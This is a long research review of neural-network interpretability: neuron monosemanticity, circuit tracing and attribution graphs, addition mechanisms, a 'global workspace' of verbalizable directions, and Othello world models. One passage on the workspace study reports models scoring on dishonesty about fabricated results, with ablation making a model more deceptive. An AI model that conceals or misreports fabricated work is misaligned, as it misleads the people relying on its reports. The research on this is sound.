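*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also reports neuron circuits that reproduce earlier findings from learned features. Neurons have the advantage that the model computes them itself, so errors from a second network can't distort the circuit. However, a small circuit may still be hard to understand, because each of the hundred neurons could have other functions on other inputs. Arora and colleagues present their results as a reason to look at neurons again, and call them a "potentially interpretable" basis.

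*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines the overlap between neurons and learned features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, and researchers use its features to trace computations through large models. Many of these features turned out to be single neurons. They read from and write to almost the same directions as a neuron, and their activations rise and fall with it. The other features varied between transcoder training runs on the same language model. They also did not match the layer's Jacobian, which describes how small changes in the layer's input affect its output.

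The first group has a much better claim to be parts of the network by Craver's criterion of independent detection, because two methods detect them and they recur across repeated training runs. The second group still contained many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. These may be useful descriptions of combinations of neurons. The paper showed that changing the training procedure could make each of them a combination of only a few neurons, with little loss of accuracy.

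### Cammarata's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence, including his own. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It holds that neurons were legible parts all along, and that researchers can study them without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

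Cammarata began by looking again at the images that most activate the cat-and-car neuron. He concluded that it detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Anyone can invent a common property after seeing the images, so the label needs to predict the neuron's response to other things. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. These examples support Cammarata's reading, because an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars would not include pool tables. He revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as what they share. This is a more modest claim than saying it detects every kind of V shape. Testing the neuron on images of plain V shapes and round-fronted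 cars would help to distinguish the two claims.

The circuit with the dog neurons matters more for superposition. If the network were storing "car" among them, some later neuron would have to recover it from the combination. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to problems with its architecture, and says weak tools made those problems look worse. After he retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

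He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided among several neurons. Superposition suggests that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron. This result is his best evidence because it could easily have gone the other way. However, it concerns image classifiers and depends on judgements of which categories are natural.

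Cammarata attributes most remaining cases of polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds inputs during training that are related to those it already responds to. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on web addresses in base64 and on some text in Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" there too. The theory predicts that each input added during training will be related to an earlier one, and Cammarata says this held wherever he looked.

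Even if the theory is correct, a chain of related steps can connect two triggers that are barely related to each other. Someone who sees the "iy" neuron fire still has to find out whether the text contained those letters or the phrase "do it yourself". Recursive generalization explains how the neuron came to have both triggers and makes it easier to guess the second from the first, but it doesn't reduce the number of triggers.

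Interpretable neurons would also not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, which can hold only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap there even if each neuron has exactly one function.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most widely quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that roughly nine in ten neuron poles do a single main job, though often with minor offshoots related to it. About 7% do two jobs that are related to each other, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In Qwen models, the activation is the product of two numbers, roughly a gate that opens or closes and a value that can be positive or negative. A positive activation adds the neuron's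 output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two poles can have different effects.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a second estimate, for GPT-2 XL. These figures measure something different from OpenAI's 1.7% from 2023, although many readers compared them.

| Estimate | Model | What the researchers counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
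| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All neurons | A short description predicts over half of the variation in activation |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |

The 70% and 1.7% figures were reached with different standards and different tools. Both are for the same model, and chance alone would shift a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points, so neither a change of model nor the sample size can explain the difference. A neuron that fires for "diy" and "do it yourself" has one main meaning by Cammarata's standard, but it could still fail OpenAI's test if the description "do-it-yourself projects" didn't predict how strongly it fires on each word. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a difference, because a neuron with two unrelated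 jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each.

Cammarata acknowledges that his results depend on how he judges whether something is one job. One choice is whether to count weaker activations. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines, which a judge could count as extra jobs or as offshoots. Another choice is whether to consider what the neuron predicts as well as what it responds to. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which Cammarata's tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. Counting only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of the neurons in the small sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough figure.

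Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this flexibility. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He doubts that it changes the overall outlook for interpretability much. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, gives the essay more credit but also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. In a fairer comparison, judges who don't know where the examples came from would apply the same standard to neurons from trained networks, neurons from untrained networks and random mixtures of examples. If the judges also found one main job in most of the random mixtures, the 90% figure would reflect people's skill at finding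 themes more than it reflects the neurons themselves.

Other critics question how much would follow from the figure even if it were right. Nanda points out that knowing a neuron's function may not reveal what it does in combination with other neurons, so a list of labels may not give a complete picture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Christopher Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because researchers with a label for every neuron would still have to work out how the neurons are organised.

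### The companion paper and its first retest

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many separate groups of neurons called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

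The team set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This gives researchers some justification for focusing on strong activations, which also have the clearest meanings, when judging a neuron's main function. However, a small rise in average loss could still hide large effects on rare inputs.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". A neuron that fires on two different-looking kinds of text has one mode if the rest of the network uses it in the same way for both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that had far more causal effect than the others. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their procedure ties the count much more closely to the network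 than judging by eye whether passages share a theme. But it changes the meaning of "one job" from one kind of input to one role in a circuit.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the team tested in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used a description to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is easy for a neuron about Colorado, for example, because most random text has nothing to do with the state. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be harder to rule out. In the second test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The second test is the most informative of the three because, like Huang's second test, it checks whether the description captures what the network needs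 from the neuron. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai tested the first result on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, dense models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

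inneratom-ai found that the 7.8% of activations Tigges and colleagues had kept didn't include the shared expert, a group of neurons active on every token, which the team had left untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still a small share. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to each expert. Grouping tokens with an ordinary clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai have yet to run this check on Goodfire's model or test the 90% estimate.

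Arora found that about a hundred neurons can control a model's choice between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai found that preserving all of a model's predictions takes 286,000 neurons per token. These findings are compatible because the smaller circuit explains only why the model prefers one verb form to the other. The larger number is also compatible with the claim that each neuron is legible, but an explanation that included so many neurons would be far too long for anyone to read.

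Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, approached the question by looking at what neurons output. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so it may respond to unrelated inputs and still do one thing. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

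## Tracing computations inside large language models

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for tracing how a language model's features work together to produce an answer. Its output is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps the model takes to reach one token on one prompt. A companion paper applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

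### How researchers build an attribution graph

The method has seven steps:

1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the outputs of the MLP layers from there on.
2. They put these reconstructions in place of the model's MLP layers. The result is called the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, they fix all attention patterns at their values in the original model and add constants that cancel the transcoder's errors. These constants become error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own.
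4. They calculate how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. An algorithm prunes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. The researchers label the remaining features and combine similar ones into groups by hand.
7. They change whole groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

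Fixing the attention patterns makes the fourth step simple. If a node s has activation aₛ and its weight to a later feature t is w, its contribution to t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w

For instance, three nodes with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 contribute 1, −0.4 and 0.3, so feature t receives 0.9 in total.

The drawback is that the graph doesn't show why the model attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how an induction head would find the name. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active just after "(B)", but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call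 their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

Later in 2025, Harish Kamath and others at Anthropic extended the method to attention scores, which they attribute to pairs of features, one at each of two positions. This makes the graphs much larger. Haiku's largest transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so two positions can have up to about 55,000 pairs.

### How closely the replacement follows the model

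Ameisen and colleagues tested the method on Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. Their figures and one from the companion paper apply to different models and samples.

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token | 50% | Research model, on tokens it predicts correctly with under 80% confidence |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% and 21.7% | Research model and Haiku |
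| Completeness | 0.80 | One example graph |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | The same graph |
| Correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of ablation | 0.72 | Pairs of features on 20 prompts |
| Prompts that gave "satisfying insight" | About a quarter | Haiku, by the team's own estimate |

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens, so error nodes account for the other 39% in that graph. Completeness is more lenient because it counts each important node whose immediate inputs are mostly known. Pruning lowered completeness in a graph for completing an acronym, from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps.

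The 50% figure excludes easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. It also excludes every token the model gets wrong, and an explanation can fit a model's correct outputs but miss most of its errors, as the indirect-object circuit did.

With the error nodes added, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes are constants that guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore disturbed both models in the same way and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. This means a long chain of steps in a graph needs more testing than a short one.

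### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital, and both sets of features lead to features that promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from Dallas to the "Austin" features.

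The team then intervened in Haiku itself. They inhibited a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | Inhibiting Dallas weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals |
| "Capital" → naming a capital | Inhibiting "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left Texas largely unchanged |
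| Naming a capital → Austin | Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals |
| Texas → Austin | Replacing Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento" |
| Dallas → Austin directly | Read off the graph |
| Why attention heads move this information to the end of the sentence | Not in the graph |

The California test is the most convincing, because general damage to the model would hardly have produced California's capital. The team took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The test also limits how strong the shortcut can be, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt and its direct edge did not keep "Austin" as the top answer. To measure the shortcut by itself, researchers would have to inhibit Dallas while holding the Texas features at their normal values.

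The effects of one feature group on the next are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention fixed, an intervention almost has to confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Only effects further along the chain have a real chance of differing from the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also settled their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

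The Dallas diagram is a mechanism sketch with one well-tested step in the middle, the Texas step. On this prompt, that step has passed the kind of intervention that level 5 of the six-level scale requires. But Ameisen and colleagues skipped level 4. They deliberately didn't measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem.

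### Goodfire's replication in GPT-2

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a task that Michael Hanna and colleagues analysed in 2023. GPT-2 Small is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a number above 11. Hanna's team found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

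Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the replacement model chose the same token as GPT-2 59% of the time. The team built a graph for the 1711 prompt, took its most influential features and calculated how each one affects every possible answer for every starting year. The match with Hanna's neurons was only partial:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promotes numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would also promote 62 after 1790.
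- Another feature affects the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promotes numbers from 10 to about 30.
- A third does so only when the starting year is 11.
- A fourth promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task, yet it ranks 14th of 137 features in influence.
- A fifth promotes even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text it also fires before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

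Several of these features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from one prompt may have let in irrelevant ones. The team also selected its examples by hand and reports no interventions, so the study confirms that the method finds interpretable features related to the task, but not that it recovers the mechanism. Hanna's circuit is also not a fully reliable standard, because it failed all three strict tests that Shi's team applied.

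### How language models add

Addition is a good test for methods like this one because researchers can list every input and check every answer. At least three teams have published accounts of how language models add numbers.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in several open models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. One neuron might fire when the result is between 150 and 180, another when the first number is even, and each promotes the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron produces the answer, but together they promote the right number most strongly. Ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of other important neurons.

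In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three open models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, previously found in small networks that do modular addition.

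Ameisen's team traced "calc: 36+59=" in Haiku and found parallel paths. One path roughly estimates the sum at around 92. Another uses only the last digits, with features that act like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so knowing that the sum ends in 5 and lies between 88 and 97 is enough to identify it as 95.

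The table entries have a mathematical explanation. Suppose a feature receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and fires when f(a) + g(b) is above zero. If it fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] > 0

The same four terms also make up [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)], so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from separate inputs of this kind, and the model needs an intermediate step.

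Interventions mostly supported the two paths. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer was still roughly the right size, and its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers. They also report first mislabelling the table-entry feature as "the sum ends in 5" after looking at ordinary text in which it fired. They noticed the mistake only because they could plot the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. A plot like that is impossible for a feature about, say, harmful requests.

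The parallel paths and the bag of heuristics are compatible. Ameisen's team found the same kinds of heuristics as Nikankin's and also traced the connections between them. The paths might also explain why Mueller's team had so little success finding a carried digit in Llama and Gemma, because a model that combines a rough sum with an exact last digit doesn't need to carry. However, nobody has shown that those models add the way Haiku does.

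The relation to trigonometry is less clear. A table can take numbers represented on circles as input, so the accounts differ partly because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the format of the numbers, while the other teams describe what individual parts do with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted waves to neurons that resemble some of Ameisen's features. But a few features in Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 95, are not naturally described by waves.

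The accounts disagree about the middle step. In a lookup table, each entry serves one combination of digits, whereas in a clock the same neurons contribute to many combinations. Researchers could test this by ablating the parts most active for 6 + 9 and measuring the damage to all other sums. If the model uses a table, errors should occur mainly for numbers ending in 6 and 9, and its answer to 7 + 8 should still end in 5. If it uses a clock, errors should rise and fall smoothly across all the digits. The comparison has to use one model. The two teams that worked on open models both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Ameisen's team studied only Anthropic's own models. A real network may well fall between the two mechanisms, because a neuron that combines enough waves can respond to a single pair of digits.

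### The global workspace claim

The Dallas experiment concerns one prompt. In July 2026, another Anthropic team reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) that a large class of such intermediate steps passes through one small set of directions. The team compares these directions to the global workspace of neuroscience. In that theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

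The team finds the directions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would shift the final layer's residual stream at that position and every later one, t′, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Combining J_ℓ with the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average over many contexts, an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. The "J-space" consists of combinations of these directions, usually no more than 25 at a time.

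When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. The team ran similar experiments for five properties of a workspace.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
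| The model can report the contents | Swap the item the model has chosen from a category, inside or outside the J-space | The new item reaches the top five answers in 59% of trials inside and 5% outside |
| Instructions can control the contents | Tell the model to think of citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the lens, and such concepts almost never appear without an instruction |
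| Reasoning uses the contents | Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes as predicted in 70% of trials, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
| Many operations can use the same contents | Swap France for China, for example, in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 swaps succeed, or 101 at double strength |
| Routine processing does not need the contents | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | The model names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

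The experiment on instructions changes only the prompt, while the other four intervene on activations. The evidence for the first property also partly follows from the method, since the team chose the directions for their effect on the model's output. The comparison with the rest of the activation partly addresses this problem. The J-space component contained only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation, and the team scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them.

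The result on reasoning was less predictable, and a similar comparison supports it. Swapping the J-space part of an intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the team held the J-space fixed, so most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is evidence against an alternative explanation the team considered, that the "ant" direction contains some of the answer "6".

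In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the strongest setting, the model could answer almost no two-step questions, but its performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements was nearly unaffected. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read them in its own output.

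### What the word "workspace" adds

One could report all these results without the term "workspace" by saying that certain directions affect verbal reports and some multi-step answers but not text continuation. The term adds the claim that these properties belong together for a reason. The team therefore predicted that if a model reasons silently with the concepts it is disposed to talk about, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change its behavior in uninterrupted tasks. They trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty when interrupted during a task. In tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (0 means open admission of a fabricated result). Ablating 176 directions for words such as "ethical" raised the score back to 0.22 and left the untrained model's score unchanged. A second test gave a weaker result, because the ablation undid only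 part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

The term "workspace" also suggests more than the team found. Workspace theory describes separate processors that compete for access to a workspace, which broadcasts back to them through loops. Gurnee and colleagues say that a transformer has no obvious separate processors and that its broadcast happens within a single pass through the layers. One experiment did show something like the sudden "ignition" that the theory predicts. When the team blended the embeddings of two countries, early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, while layers from about a third of the way through switched sharply to one country or the other. The team does not know whether this reflects the same kind of competition as in the brain.

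A more basic difficulty is that the claim about routine processing is easy to adjust. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic". Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that depends on the J-space. Swaps of number words also often failed, which could mean either that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or that its representation of them doesn't line up with single tokens. The claim would be much harder to adjust if researchers sorted tasks into flexible and automatic ones before running the ablations.

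Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory and wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response, so their commentary is more like peer review than an independent retest. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question, and their five properties concern only what the model does with information.

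## Evidence that networks contain world models

In the experiments on Dallas and on the animal that spins webs, researchers found single intermediate facts inside language models. A world model has to contain many facts about a situation and keep them up to date. Researchers use "world model" for three claims, each of which needs its own test. Let s be the state of a world, such as the position of every piece on a board, and let T be the rule by which an action a changes s into a new state, T(s, a).

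| Claim | Test it needs | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding: the activations contain s | A simple probe reads s from them, and does so better than suitable controls | The probe does as well on an untrained network |
| Use: the output depends on s | Researchers change the represented state, and the output changes to fit the new one | The output still fits the old state |
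| Rules: the network contains T | Researchers set a state and supply an action, and the network represents the right next state, even for unfamiliar combinations | Only familiar combinations lead to the right state |

Li and colleagues deliberately left the effects of actions out of their 2025 definition, so it covers only the first two claims. The definition in this report requires all three.

### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

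The best-known case involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who has only a list of the moves so far must work out all these changes to know which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of tile names, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This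 copy's predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

The team then trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, but probes with a hidden layer did far better. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work as well as those with a hidden layer when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of colours.

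| Probe | Labels | Lowest error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 26.7% on an untrained network |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 25.4% on an untrained network |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 38.2% from guessing each tile's likeliest state |

Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so recovering a disc's colour means combining whose disc it is with whether the move is odd or even. This combination is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. The first linear probes failed because researchers had labelled the discs by colour instead of as "mine" or "yours". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Nanda and colleagues also probed an untrained network, but that probe was wrong at least 63% of the time. Guessing the most likely state would be much more accurate, so the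 untrained network is a poor control.

Both teams also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves in the predictions and legal moves missing from them as errors, and found an average of 0.12 per case, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs and at most 6% of cases contained any.

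On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with a baseline of 2.59. The network could not have memorised the right answers for these boards, so this is the strongest evidence that it works out legal moves from a representation of the tiles. Nanda's team got similar results by adding a single "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The network averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour this way, and 0.02 when they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

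The network seems to have ways of finding legal moves besides using the board it represents. In the second half of the game, Nanda's team often found the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because most tiles are full by then and a simpler check may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the represented board still worked in late games, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988. The evidence that the network uses the board is at level 3 of the report's scale, but it doesn't show how the network updates the board.

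### Local rules in place of a general one

A person would work out the board after each move by updating the previous board. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because each update takes at least one layer and the network has eight layers for up to 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, says that the network instead seems to combine many rules that each apply to a small part of the board.

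One neuron, for example, activates if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The network doesn't reuse this rule for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron is sometimes wrong because its activation doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers correct the mistake. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and the researchers found neurons in three layers that detect 75.2% of them almost perfectly.

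In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activation. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the tree explained over 70% of the variation. To test the rules these trees describe, they ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a move legal. The probability of that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases, compared with 9.4% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The ablated neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most cases other parts of the network kept the move's probability from falling that far.

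This is a mechanism sketch of the update rule, and it resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin's team found in arithmetic. The probe and intervention results hold regardless of how the network computes the board, though some readers take the sketch as evidence against a world model. One reader argued in a comment on the interim report that many local rules may be close to the best solution for this architecture. The eight-layer limit makes this plausible, but it remains a conjecture without a worked-out alternative.

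### The retest across seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

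Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes. They learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured how similar the mapped activations were to the second model's. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. They concluded that the models had learned much the same representation of the board, and they regard this as stronger evidence than the original experiments provided.

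The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. A model's final activations determine its predictions, so the activations of two models that predict similar moves may align well whether or not either model represents a board. The models Yuan and Søgaard compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, they still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, yet one pair of them reached the highest similarity, 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard report no interventions, so their study extends the behavioural result to more models but adds little to the evidence that a network uses its representation of the board.

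### Why decoding is weak evidence

A powerful enough probe could compute the Othello board itself, even from a network that had only passed on the list of moves. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They point out that a probe's results depend on its own abilities as well as on the representations it is given.

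Their example task is labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could do this by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without any information about grammar. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same throughout the text. "Walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, and its selectivity is

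selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate but has a selectivity of 25 points instead of 5, so its result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective.

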